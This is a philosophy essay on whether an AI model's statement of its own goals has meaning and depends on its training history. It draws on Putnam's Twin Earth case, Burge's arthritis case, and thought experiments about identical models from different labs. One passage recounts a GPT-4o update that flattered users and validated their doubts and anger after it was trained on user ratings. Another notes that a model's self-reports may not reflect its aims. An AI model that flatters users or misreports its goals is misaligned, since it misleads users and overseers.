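# What an AI model's statements about its own goals mean: inner states, training history, and the arguments of Putnam and Burge

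## The question, and three cases of identical models with different pasts

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and companies use such models to build chatbots. People often ask a chatbot about itself, and if they ask what it is for, it may well answer, "My goal is to help users." A first-person statement that a model makes about itself is called a self-report. Developers and safety researchers want to know a model's goals before they rely on it, and the easiest way to look for them is to ask the model. How useful its self-report is depends on what the statement means and on what, if anything, it describes in the model.

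Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what gives words and thoughts their meaning. Internalists hold that the meaning of a thought depends only on what is inside the thinker. Externalists hold that it depends partly on outside facts, such as the thinker's surroundings, community or past. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave the best-known arguments for externalism, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls it the more popular position. The dispute is unusually definite for a language model, because the inside of the model is a list of numbers in a file and its past is a training process that somebody ran and could have recorded. The question is whether the numbers alone determine what "My goal is to help users" means, and what goal lies behind it, or whether these also depend on the model's past.

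### Four questions about one sentence

The sentence raises four questions, which are easy to run together:

1. What does it mean?
2. Is it true?
3. Does the model have any inner state with that content, a state about users getting help?
4. Is the sentence evidence of such a state?

The answers to these questions can differ. The slogan "Our goal is happy customers" on a delivery van has a clear meaning, although nothing in the van has a goal. A model might contain a state about users getting help that only records what its developers want. That state has the right content, but the model's statement that it aims to help users would still be false. If the model does aim to help users, the statement is true, but its developers might have trained it to recite those words in a way that would have worked on a model with any other aim. The statement would then give a listener no evidence of the model's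 aim.

Philosophers have not even settled whether a model's words mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that they don't, and answers the externalist reply with Saul Kripke's point that a speaker who borrows a word from others must intend to use it as they do. Grindrod (2024) proposes testing models against theories of linguistic meaning without first asking whether they have mental states with content. On that approach, a model's words could mean something even if the model had no thoughts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take up the separate question of whether the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, looking at its internal representations and its dispositions to act.

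### How training produces a model

The program inside a chatbot is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of differing strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and even a small model has more than a billion of them. When a user types a message, the program splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns the tokens into numbers, and combines these with the weights layer by layer. The intermediate results are called activations. They exist only while the network is processing that message, whereas the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. The network finally produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so it writes a sentence such as "My goal is to help users" one token at a time.

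A model's weights start out random, and its output is gibberish. Training changes the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that "training" here means a procedure that adjusts numbers to reduce a measure of error, and is nothing like human instruction. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts the next token of an existing text. An algorithm then calculates how a slight change to each weight would have made the actual next token more probable, and makes the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing.

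Pretraining produces a model that continues any kind of text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on narrower material. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. It first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, the developer's system gives each one a reward score, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

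Some reward scores reflect what human judges prefer, and others come from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs or a sum is right. The update rule uses the score but no information about where it came from.

The model could therefore have learned the sentence about helping users in several ways. People and companies wrote sentences like it in the pretraining text, a developer may have put it into the example responses used in training, and reward scores may have favoured it.

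### Content, reference, attitude and goal

The content of a word, sentence or mental state is what it means or is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of the thought that blossoms are forming. A theory of content has to explain why this thought is about blossoms forming, rather than about the sun shining or about nothing at all. Reference is a narrower notion, the relation between a word and the thing or kind of thing it picks out. "Water" refers to a certain liquid, and "users" refers to certain people.

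An attitude is the way someone or something holds a content, such as believing it, wanting it, or merely thinking it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) insists on distinguishing attitudes in AI. He observes that a system believing that an earthquake has occurred is different from a system having an earthquake as its goal. The content is the same in both cases, but the attitude is different, and that difference is what safety researchers care about.

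A goal is a state of a system that steers its behaviour towards an outcome, and the outcome is the goal's content. Even a thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal in this sense, and Chalmers uses that example so that we can discuss an AI system's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, similarly holds that a system values paperclips in the relevant sense if it processes its input so as to produce ever more of them, whatever else it may lack. Petersen also separates final goals from instrumental ones. The chess program AlphaZero learned to protect its queen as a means of winning, so it will give the queen up when that wins the game. A model may likewise have helping users as a final goal or only as a means to some further outcome, and the statement "My goal is to help users" is consistent with both.

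Chalmers suggests where in a network to look for such states. Attitudes that are active at a given moment would be in the activations, and standing attitudes, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights. An interpreter who finds such a state must still determine what it is about. Petersen thinks that examining a machine's state is typically not enough to determine the content of its values. Chalmers says an interpreter may start from the network's history as well as its weights and activations, along with relevant facts about its environment. It is hard to judge how much the history matters from ordinary models, because all these facts vary at once.

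### The same arithmetic gives the same weights

Training is arithmetic, and this makes cleaner cases possible. Write $w_t$ for the full list of weights after $t$ steps, $x_t$ for the text used at the next step and $r_t$ for the scores, if there are any. The code contains an update rule $U$, and

$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t, x_t, r_t).$$

A seed, which is a starting number for the random number generator, fixes the initial weights $w_0$ and every random choice after them. Two runs with the same code and seed therefore begin with equal weights. If the strings and scores are also equal at every step, the weights remain equal throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the model itself produces part of the text, but equal weights, prompts and random choices give equal responses, so the argument still holds as long as the scores for those responses agree. The formula has no term for the lake, the laboratory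 or the customer that caused $x_t$ or $r_t$ to be what they were.

For the same code to give identical results on different computers, they must also add numbers in the same order. Computers round after nearly every operation, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$ in the last digits, and different chips add long sums in different orders. According to Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, this is why someone who follows a published recipe exactly still ends up with slightly different weights. They removed the variation by fixing the order of every sum and by computing each random number from the seed and a position in the sequence. Their model was trained for 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens, and an outsider can replay any one of those steps on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. Less effort is needed when the hardware matches. *eTracer* (2026) reports that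 repeated runs with fixed seeds and deterministic settings produced bit-identical models.

### Three constructed cases

The following three cases are thought experiments about models that nobody has built. The models have identical weights but different pasts.

**The reservoir pair.** Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical make-up, abbreviated XYZ. Its people call this liquid "water". Suppose that a developer on each planet collects a large body of text and that the two collections match letter for letter, although the writers on Earth drank and wrote about H₂O and those on Twin Earth drank and wrote about XYZ. The collections have to leave out chemistry, because textbooks on the two planets would give different formulas. Putnam avoided this problem by setting his original story in 1750, when nobody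 on either planet knew the formula. The fine-tuning data, which concerns reservoir upkeep, also matches, including the scores. Both developers use the same code and seed, so they end up with the same weights.

Now someone carries the file from Twin Earth to Earth, and engineers install the two models at identical waterworks there, with the same sensors and instructions. Each model produces the sentence "My goal is to keep the water clean." The tanks at both sites hold H₂O. Because the models' present surroundings match, any difference in meaning must come from their pasts. Those pasts differ in what Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, call the natural histories of the strings, which connect written words to the things their writers dealt with. The question is whether "water" in the second model's sentence refers to the liquid in the tank or to the liquid on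 the planet where its texts came from, and whether its goal, if it has one, concerns the same liquid as the word.

Models also work better than people as examples of exact twins. A human body is mostly water, so a person on a planet without H₂O could not be an exact physical double of anyone on Earth. This problem does not arise for models, because a list of weights contains no water.

In the two-lab case, Lab A and Lab B use the same pretraining text, code and seed, and both state that their aim is for the model to "help users". They fine-tune on conversations that match word for word, but score them differently. Lab A's staff check whether the user's problem was solved, for example whether the repaired program runs or the refund arrived, and enter 1 if it was and 0 if not. Lab B's staff ask the user, "Are you satisfied?", and enter 1 for yes and 0 for no. Neither check appears in any text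 the model receives. The two scores happen to agree on every training example, so the labs apply the same updates and get the same weights. Both models then output "My goal is to help users."

After training, the two measures can give different results. Suppose a user asks either model about a tax form, gets a confident but wrong answer, and leaves delighted. The models always behave identically, so both would give this answer. It counts as a failure by the measure Lab A used and a success by Lab B's. The question is whether the models' goals are about different things, so that one model has missed its goal and the other has reached it, or whether the measures belong only to the labs and don't affect what the goals are about.

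Developers use both kinds of score. OpenAI lists "are the answers correct" and "do users like them" as separate considerations in setting its reward signals. In April 2025 it released an update to its model GPT-4o, trained with an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The perfect agreement between Lab A and Lab B is therefore an assumption that would soon fail in practice. Developers also distinguish the two outcomes when they state their aims. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, states that helpfulness does not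 mean "pleasing the user".

**The chance copy.** Suppose a faulty storage device fills with random bits that happen to match a trained model's file exactly. Donaghy and colleagues' model has 1.61 billion weights at 16 bits each, or nearly 26 billion bits, so the odds against this are about 2 to the power of 26 billion to one. It will never happen, but it is logically and physically possible. To exclude history entirely, suppose also that the software that turns the network's numbers into letters arose by a similar accident. Given the same input, the chance copy produces "My goal is to help users" with exactly the same probability as the trained model.

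No text, score or developer helped produce that sentence. An ordinary copy, unlike the chance copy, is made by an engineer from the original file, so its weights come indirectly from the original's training. The idea of a chance copy comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters 2014) discusses the story as a leading objection to theories that tie content to a history of selection. In the version in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, lightning strikes the Florida Everglades and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson assembles itself there, with the same brain but none of his past.

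### Why equal weights matter

Real differences in training nearly always change the weights, and often visibly change the output. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on identical data with identical objectives, varying only the random starting weights or the order of the texts. A classifier could still tell the models' outputs apart, although the effect of the order faded as training went on. Models from two real labs with different scoring methods would differ far more. They would act differently, and if someone then concluded that their goals had different contents, an internalist could agree and explain the difference by the weights.

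That answer is not available when the two models in a pair have equal weights. Given the same input and the same random choices, they have the same activations and give the same output, so anyone who thinks their goals differ in content has to appeal to the past. Those who think the contents are the same have to say that this part of the past makes no difference. An externalist could say this too. Both models in the reservoir pair run at waterworks on Earth, and an externalist might hold that the liquid now in the tanks determines what "water" refers to.

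Because the two models are identical, an auditor who interviewed both, traced every activation and tested them on any task still couldn't tell which file came from Lab A and which from Lab B. To find out, the auditor would need the labs' records of how they arrived at the scores.

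## Putnam and Burge: how surroundings and community enter into meaning and thought

A lab's records can bear on what its model means only if what a thinker means depends partly on facts outside the thinker. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that it does, for people using ordinary words such as "water" and "elm". Tyler Burge then extended the argument from words to beliefs, hopes and wants. This matters for a model's goals because a goal can have content even if nobody puts it into words.

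### Two assumptions about meaning

The traditional theory of meaning, according to Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, rests on two assumptions:

1. To know what a term means is simply to be in a particular psychological state.
2. The meaning of a term determines its extension, which is the set of things the term is true of. Terms with the same meaning therefore have the same extension.

The extension of a general word is the set of things it refers to, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Two terms can have the same extension but different meanings. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals, but they don't mean the same thing. Philosophers took it for granted that two terms with the same meaning could not have different extensions, and Putnam remarks that nobody had argued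 for this.

Putnam understands "psychological state" in a narrow sense, as a state that does not require anything to exist except the thinker. Jealousy of a neighbour is not a narrow state, since there has to be a neighbour. Let $N$ be a speaker's total narrow state, $M$ the meaning the speaker attaches to a given word, and $E$ the extension of the word in that speaker's mouth. For any two speakers $a$ and $b$, the assumptions together give

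$$N(a)=N(b)\;\Rightarrow\;M(a)=M(b)\;\Rightarrow\;E(a)=E(b).$$

If even one pair of speakers were in the same narrow state but used a word with different extensions, at least one of the assumptions would be false.

In Putnam's Twin Earth example, Oscar is a typical English speaker on Earth in 1750, and his counterpart on Twin Earth has the same feelings, thoughts and inner speech. Neither knows any chemistry. Oscar's word "water" is true of H₂O and his twin's is true of XYZ, so the two words have different extensions even though nothing in the speakers' heads differs.

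Putnam argues that the word already had that extension in 1750, when nobody could have told the two liquids apart. He bases this on how people teach such words. Someone points to a glass and says, "This liquid is water." The teacher assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of the stuff that people nearby call "water", and would withdraw the lesson if it turned out to hold gin. If the assumption is correct, the sample sets a standard by which a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff we actually call "water". Scientists may need a long time to find out what makes two samples the same liquid. An Englishman of 1750 who came across XYZ would have called it "water" and been wrong, and chemists some fifty years later could have explained the mistake.

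The word "actually" in that standard means that the standard is still the liquid in our own lakes, even when we imagine a world whose lakes hold XYZ. We have therefore imagined a world with something other than water in its lakes, not a world in which water is XYZ.

### Elms, beeches and the division of linguistic labour

Nobody in 1750 could tell the liquids apart, but Putnam also gives examples in which experts can distinguish the substances. In one, the words "aluminium" and "molybdenum" are switched on Twin Earth, where pots are made of molybdenum. Ordinary speakers can't tell the two metals apart, though a metallurgist on either planet could do so in minutes. When two ordinary speakers in the same narrow state, one on each planet, say "aluminium", they refer to different metals.

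In his next example, set on Earth, Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet his word "elm" is true of elms and not of beeches. If he points at a beech and says that the elm is dying, he has made a mistake about the tree. To show that nothing in his head accounts for this, we can imagine a twin with the same head who lives where people have swapped the two names. The twin refers to beeches when he says "elm". Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

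Putnam explains such cases by a division of linguistic labour. Everyone to whom gold matters, including people who wear or sell gold rings, needs the word "gold". Only a few need to know how to test whether a metal is gold, because the others can rely on them. The average speaker therefore learns nothing that would fix the extension of "gold", although the community as a whole can fix it. Putnam hypothesises that every community has some words like this, but he gives "chair" as an exception. He compares words such as "gold" to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

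Putnam still placed stereotypes and thoughts inside the head. A stereotype is an ordinary speaker's standard picture of a kind, and it may be rich (a tiger has stripes) or very thin (an elm is a common tree that sheds its leaves). More importantly, he described Oscar and his twin as duplicates in their thoughts, and he compared "water" to indexicals, words such as "I", "now" and "here" whose reference changes with the occasion. When Oscar and his twin each think "I have a headache", they think about different people, but their concepts of themselves need not differ. If "water" works in the same way, the twins share one thought and apply it to different liquids. The two models in the reservoir pair might likewise share one goal that applies to a different liquid in each case.

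### How far to trust the examples

Some critics reject Putnam's starting judgement about 1750. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Eddy Zemach's complaint that Putnam merely stipulates what the word meant before modern chemistry. D. H. Mellor added that people choose specimens to fit what they already know about a kind, so the specimens can hardly have fixed the usage. Externalists have responded by giving less weight to any original act of pointing. Experimental philosophers have also asked ordinary people about such stories and received differing answers. Edouard Machery and colleagues concluded from this that intuitions about cases do not settle which theory of reference is right.

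Noam Chomsky objects that "reference" and "extension" are technical terms, so people have no ordinary intuitions about them to consult. He also doubts that chemical composition determines what everyday words apply to. If someone dips a tea bag into a cup of water, the cup then holds tea. If a waterworks puts tea into its reservoir as a purifier, a cup filled from the tap holds water, even if its contents are chemically identical to those of the first cup. This is a good reason to doubt that molecular structure alone determines what counts as water. It does not show that the speaker's inner state determines it, since the two cups differ in where their contents came from and what people did with them.

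Putnam imagined a planet where the words "elm" and "beech" are swapped, but real languages contain a similar pair, so his point about experts and communities does not need doubtful chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives Peter Ludlow's example of "chicory" and "endive", whose meanings are swapped between British and American English. Most people cannot tell the two salad greens apart. A Briton and an American who know equally little about them may be alike inside in every relevant respect when each says that chicory is delicious, but they are praising different vegetables.

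### The arthritis case

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years. He believes that the arthritis in his wrists and fingers hurts more than the arthritis in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that arthritis is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor this, she replies that it is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. He is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

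In his second step, Burge imagines the same patient in a different community. The patient has the same body from birth, has the same pains and mental images, and hears and speaks the same words at the same times. But in this community, doctors use "arthritis", and dictionaries define it, to also cover various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh, so he uses the word correctly when he says, "I have arthritis in my thigh."

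The third step is to judge what he believes in the imagined community, where nobody has a word that means arthritis. It is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion there, so he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis. His beliefs are about the wider group of ailments. The contents of his beliefs therefore differ between the two situations, although his body, experience and behaviour are the same in both. Burge adds that the patient could have died right after voicing his fear, before the doctor replied, so the difference does not depend on his hearing a correction.

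Burge's arthritis case requires only a word that the patient understands incompletely and a community whose usage can settle what he has left open. Arthritis need not be a natural kind such as water or gold, whose members share an underlying nature for scientists to discover. Burge therefore claimed that the argument applies very widely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a list of the kinds of word he could have used instead, which includes artefact terms, colour adjectives, social role terms and action verbs. "User" is a social role term and "help" is an action verb. In one of Burge's own examples, someone who thinks that a contract must be in writing has a false belief about contracts, not a true belief about something else.

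Burge later traced the pattern to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* calls a lack of omniscience. We can think about a kind of thing while being wrong or ignorant about its nature. We can then conceive of surroundings in which our mistaken beliefs would be true, and in those surroundings we would be thinking about something else.

### Does the patient have a concept of his own?

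Several philosophers argue instead that the patient has his own concept, often labelled "tharthritis", which covers ailments of the thigh as well as the joints. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent Bach takes the odd inferences the patient would draw as evidence that he has some notion other than arthritis. Crane (1991), in *All The Difference in the World*, argues that the patient has the same dispositions to behave in both communities and so has the same beliefs. Farkas, in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, describes a similar reply to another of Burge's examples, in which a person sees small shadows in one setting and cracks in the other. She writes that the natural way to resist the externalist is to say that the person has one concept throughout that covers both shadows and cracks.

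In a 2000 book, Gabriel Segal supports this account with an argument from Brian Loar. Suppose the patient moves to France and learns to use "arthrite" correctly, as the name of a joint disease, without realising that it translates "arthritis". He will accept "I have arthritis in my thigh" but reject its exact French translation. He is not being irrational, so he must have two ways of thinking, even though the two words have the same meaning in the public languages. This is a convincing reason to deny that everyone who uses a word thinks with exactly the concept that experts attach to it. Segal also concludes that the patient's English word does not stand for arthritis at all, which is harder to accept. A person can think of one man in two ways, as a pianist and as a statesman, without knowing that the pianist is the statesman. The patient may likewise have two ways of thinking about one disease.

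Burge replies that we ordinarily take people at their word when we report their thoughts. The patient's family would say that he thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, and they would be right. The patient also holds himself responsible to common usage. When the doctor corrects him, he changes his mind about what is wrong with him. If he had been thinking of tharthritis all along, his belief would have been true, the doctor would have taught him only about vocabulary, and he could have answered that he still had the condition he meant.

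*Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge* questions this evidence. People sometimes stop asserting a sentence just to match their neighbours' usage, without thinking that they had believed anything false. A Briton who moves to New York soon stops calling the floor above street level "the first floor", but doesn't conclude that his earlier beliefs about buildings were false. The patient's next step helps to distinguish a change of words from a change of belief. He has only changed his words if he asks what the disease in his wrists and thigh is properly called, but he has given up a belief if he starts to look for a second disease.

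Burge admits that a person who half understands a notion will usually also have some other content that roughly fits his understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is then little reason to credit the patient with thoughts about arthritis as well, and that Burge never specifies how much understanding such thoughts require. The patient's readiness to accept correction gives Burge some reason to credit him with them. That readiness is an inner fact about the patient, since he has it in both communities, but whose correction he would be accepting depends on his surroundings. If this is right, outer facts settle what a deferring person is thinking about, even if inner facts settle whether he defers.

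### "Other Bodies": the difference reaches thoughts about water

Three years later, Burge (1982) returned to Twin Earth in *Other Bodies* to argue that Putnam's example showed more than Putnam had thought. The paper begins with a case in which surroundings make no difference to thought. Alfred looks at an apple and believes that it is wholesome. If someone had replaced it with a rotten apple that looked identical, his belief would have been false, but he would have believed the same thing about the new apple.

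Suppose Adam, who knows no chemistry, says, "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope." His duplicate on Twin Earth produces the same sounds. We report Adam's hope with the word "water", and we cannot freely replace it with another expression for the same liquid. Adam may hope that there is water nearby without hoping that there is H₂O nearby, or that there is some of the liquid that covers most of the Earth. The word "water" in the report therefore specifies how Adam thinks of the liquid as well as which liquid it is. It would be wrong to use the same word to report the duplicate's hope, because he has had no dealings with water. Burge concludes that the two men hope for different things, and so their thoughts differ in content.

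*Other Bodies* gives two arguments for this judgement. First, the duplicate has never met water or anyone who has met it, and no word in his language translates ours, so it would be a mystery how he acquired the concept of water. Second, if he did have the concept, most of his everyday beliefs would be false, because he would believe that water fills his bath and falls as rain. But we have no reason to call his beliefs false and Adam's true, since both men learned their words in the same way and use them equally successfully. Their beliefs can also differ in truth. If a joker tells each man, "Water lacks oxygen," and XYZ happens to contain none, Adam acquires a false belief and his duplicate a true one.

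The obstacle to this conclusion was Putnam's comparison of "water" with indexicals, which Burge rebuts with an example. Suppose that "water" meant "the same liquid as the stuff we call 'water' around here". Adam and his colleagues land on Twin Earth, still speaking English, and come to call XYZ "water". Adam looks at a river of XYZ and says, "Water flows in that stream." On the proposed meaning his statement is true, because "here" now refers to Twin Earth. On Putnam's own account it is false, because there is no water on Twin Earth. So "water", unlike "here", keeps its reference when the speaker travels. The people of Twin Earth use the same sounds with another meaning, but that does not make our word "water" an indexical, just as "bachelor" would not become one if foreigners used it for male senators.

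Putnam later gave up the indexical view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* describes the resulting correction to his slogan as the view that meanings are in the head, but the world outside it partly determines which meanings they are. Burge also holds that people can ordinarily know what they are thinking without first investigating their surroundings.

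Burge sets fairly generous conditions for having a concept. He allows that Adam could think about water without ever having touched any, if he learned the word from others, and that a chemist could arrive at the concept by theory before anyone had found the liquid. He also thinks a man with no fellow speakers could probably acquire the concept by dealing with water directly. But he finds it incredible that someone as ignorant of chemistry as Adam could have the concept if his world contained neither water nor other speakers.

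### Which words in a goal report the arguments touch

Putnam's argument about water and Burge's argument about arthritis apply to different sets of words. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers offers a test that separates them. A person uses a word deferentially if what they refer to with it depends on how others use it. A word is Twin-Earthable if someone could use it non-deferentially and a twin's corresponding use could still have a different extension. Twins are thinkers with the same conscious experience (if any) and the same functional organisation, meaning that their inner states lead to one another and to behaviour in the same way. Models with identical weights running on the same software have the same functional organisation.

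"Water" passes the test because the liquid itself can differ without the speaker noticing, but "zero" fails it. Two people could perhaps mean different numbers by "zero" if each deferred to a different community about its meaning, but Chalmers excludes such deferential uses because almost any word would pass if they counted. He also argues that Putnam's reasoning does not extend to the core uses of "bachelor", "friend", "action", "cause" or "and". *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* reports Paul Boghossian's condition that a Twin Earth case for "water" requires two distinct natural kinds, one on each planet. This helps explain why the reasoning does not extend to a word like "friend", since nobody expects all friends to share a hidden substance.

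Chalmers does not discuss "user", "help" or "harm", but his test is easy to apply to them:

| Word | Could the thing itself differ unnoticed, as in Putnam's case? | Could the community's usage differ, as in Burge's case? |
|---|---|---|
| water | Yes: H₂O or XYZ | Yes |
| user | Hardly: people are users because of what they do with a product | Yes: the word may or may not cover a company that runs the service |
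| help | Hardly: no hidden nature unites all cases of helping | Yes: the word may or may not cover advice that pleases and fails |
| harm | Only for particular harms, such as poisoning by a certain substance | Yes: the word may or may not cover hurt feelings |
| zero | No | Only if the speaker leaves its meaning to others |

Some philosophers would put more words in the same class as "water". Güngör (2023) describes a proposal to extend Putnam's account to words for artefacts, with an object's function replacing hidden structure. Others think the class is already too large. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, denies that the arthritis case shows that Putnam's result holds for all general terms. *Linguistic labor and its division* warns against modelling every division of linguistic labour on natural kinds. The warning applies to "user", because no laboratory test could show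 that everyone had been misapplying the word, as a chemical test could for "water". If anyone has authority over "user", it is the people who draft contracts and product terms, and they can decide to change what it covers.

Putnam's argument therefore applies much less to "My goal is to help users" than to "My goal is to keep the water clean." Burge's argument can apply to the first statement, but only if the model understands "help" or "user" incompletely and defers to a community whose usage would complete its understanding. Training text limits how often this can happen. Burge's patient had heard too little about arthritis to have the mistake corrected, whereas a model learns from billions of sentences. If two communities used "help" differently in everyday life, their texts would differ, and so would the weights of models trained on them. The texts could be identical only if the difference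 in usage never came up in writing.

The arthritis case also doesn't distinguish the two labs' models by itself. Lab A and Lab B belong to one community, train on the same text and state the same aim in the same English, so under Burge's argument "help" has the same meaning in both models. If the models' goals differ in content, the difference must come from the scores.

### The externalist verdict on the reservoir pair

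Suppose these arguments apply to models, so that a model's words can refer and training on a community's writing can do for a model what growing up in that community does for a person. The model from Twin Earth is then in the same position as Adam's duplicate after a flight to Earth. It was trained on texts by people who had never encountered H₂O, so its word "water" refers to XYZ. When both models report, "The water in the tank is clean," the Earth model's report is true but the Twin Earth model's is not, because the tank contains no XYZ.

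If *Other Bodies* is right about hopes and beliefs, the same holds for whatever goals the models have. The Earth model's goal is that H₂O stay clean, and the other model's goal is that XYZ stay clean. Both open the same valves and run the same filters, but only the Earth model achieves its goal, because the other treats the wrong liquid. An engineer who logs that each model aims to keep the water clean is right about the Earth model and wrong about the other. The argument from truth applies here too. If the imported model's "water" stood for H₂O, nearly everything it had learned about lakes and rain would be false of the lakes and rain its writers were describing.

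This verdict depends on Burge's objection to the indexical view. If "water" worked like "here", the imported model's word would have started referring to H₂O when the file reached Earth, and the two models would not differ in any way.

A long stay might change the verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Burge's view, a person secretly moved between the planets would keep the old contents for a while and gradually acquire new ones through dealings with the new surroundings. A model whose weights stay fixed has no obvious way to change gradually like this. But engineers on Earth wrote its instructions, and if it uses "water" in deference to whoever is instructing it, the word refers to H₂O from the first instruction. The verdict that the pair differ therefore depends on models taking their meanings from the writers of their training text rather than from the people they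 work for now.

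## Whether a model's words keep the reference they had in human text

A model's word "water" can inherit its meaning from the people who wrote the training text only if the model stands in the right relation to them. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O because he learned the word from people who had contact with H₂O, and he kept using it as they did. A language model has had contact only with the writers' sentences, which it received as strings of token numbers. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. If it is not, "help" and "users" in "My goal is to help users" may refer to nothing.

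### Peano, Luke and the ants

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine seeing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" twice at a picnic. Ants happen to trace it in the sand, and a friend taking a logic class sends it in a text message. The ants' trail means nothing, but the friend's message is about the mathematician Peano, and it is false because Gödel proved the result.

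Luke first heard of Peano from a one-sentence article that mistakenly said something about Peano that is really true of Gödel. That is the only substantial thing he believes about Peano, and he couldn't tell the two men apart, yet his word "Peano" still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the word's natural history: Luke has joined a community whose use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano. Suppose engineers train a model on the same article, and it outputs the same sentence. Its word "Peano" then has the same history as Luke's. Luke has never seen or touched Peano, so his case counts against the common objection that a model's words can't refer because it has never seen or touched the things it writes about.

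This history helps Luke because he belongs to the community, so the argument works for a model only if the model belongs to it too. Mandelkern and Linzen have no decisive argument that it does, but they answer some reasons for denying it. Membership may require the ability to draw the usual inferences, such as the one from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Models should be able to learn these, since they learn how words relate to other words. Membership may also require intending a word to refer to whatever it refers to in the community. Small children refer to things without ever thinking about communities, so this intention would have to be implicit, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have it.

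They end with a hypothetical man, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write fluently, most people would take his word "Peano" to refer to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference, but it leaves open whether reference requires intentions, because Izzy is human, and when he writes "Get me out of here!" we readily assume he means it.

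### What a word's history leaves open

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag replies that a word's history does not in general explain its reference. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between the two. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, so syphilis explains why John developed it and José, who had no syphilis, did not. Similarly, the history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because nobody on Earth has dealt with XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because whenever people used it in the presence of H₂O, oxygen was present too.

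Appealing to experts does not easily fix this. Ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure samples of H₂O and not to pure oxygen. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, and a chemist who wants a warm water bath is less strict about what counts as water than one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes. Speakers would therefore have to defer to exactly the right expert uses, and Ostertag doubts that anyone can explain how they do this without mentioning their beliefs or abilities.

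"Help" raises a similar difficulty. People have often used the word when one person solved another's problem, and the other person was usually pleased too. The history of its use alone therefore cannot determine whether "help" refers to solving the problem or pleasing the person.

This objection is stronger against a theory of how words first get their reference than against a theory of how speakers pass it on. Peano's contemporaries used his name for the man and not for, say, his left arm, and Luke didn't have to settle that again. A model might likewise take over a word whose reference humans had already settled. But it would have to borrow the word, and a causal chain from the text to the model may not amount to borrowing. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if the model could intend them to, or if reference did not require deference to others' usage, but he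 doubts that either condition holds.

### Borrowing with and without an intention

Kripke requires a borrower to intend to use a word as others do, which excludes cases like his example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye defend a broader requirement in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see it is a cricket bat. Her statement still seems false, so the meaning of "bat" depends on what she intended, not on what her listeners would naturally assume. They argue that this holds for all language, because any string of letters has endless possible interpretations and something about the speaker has to select one.

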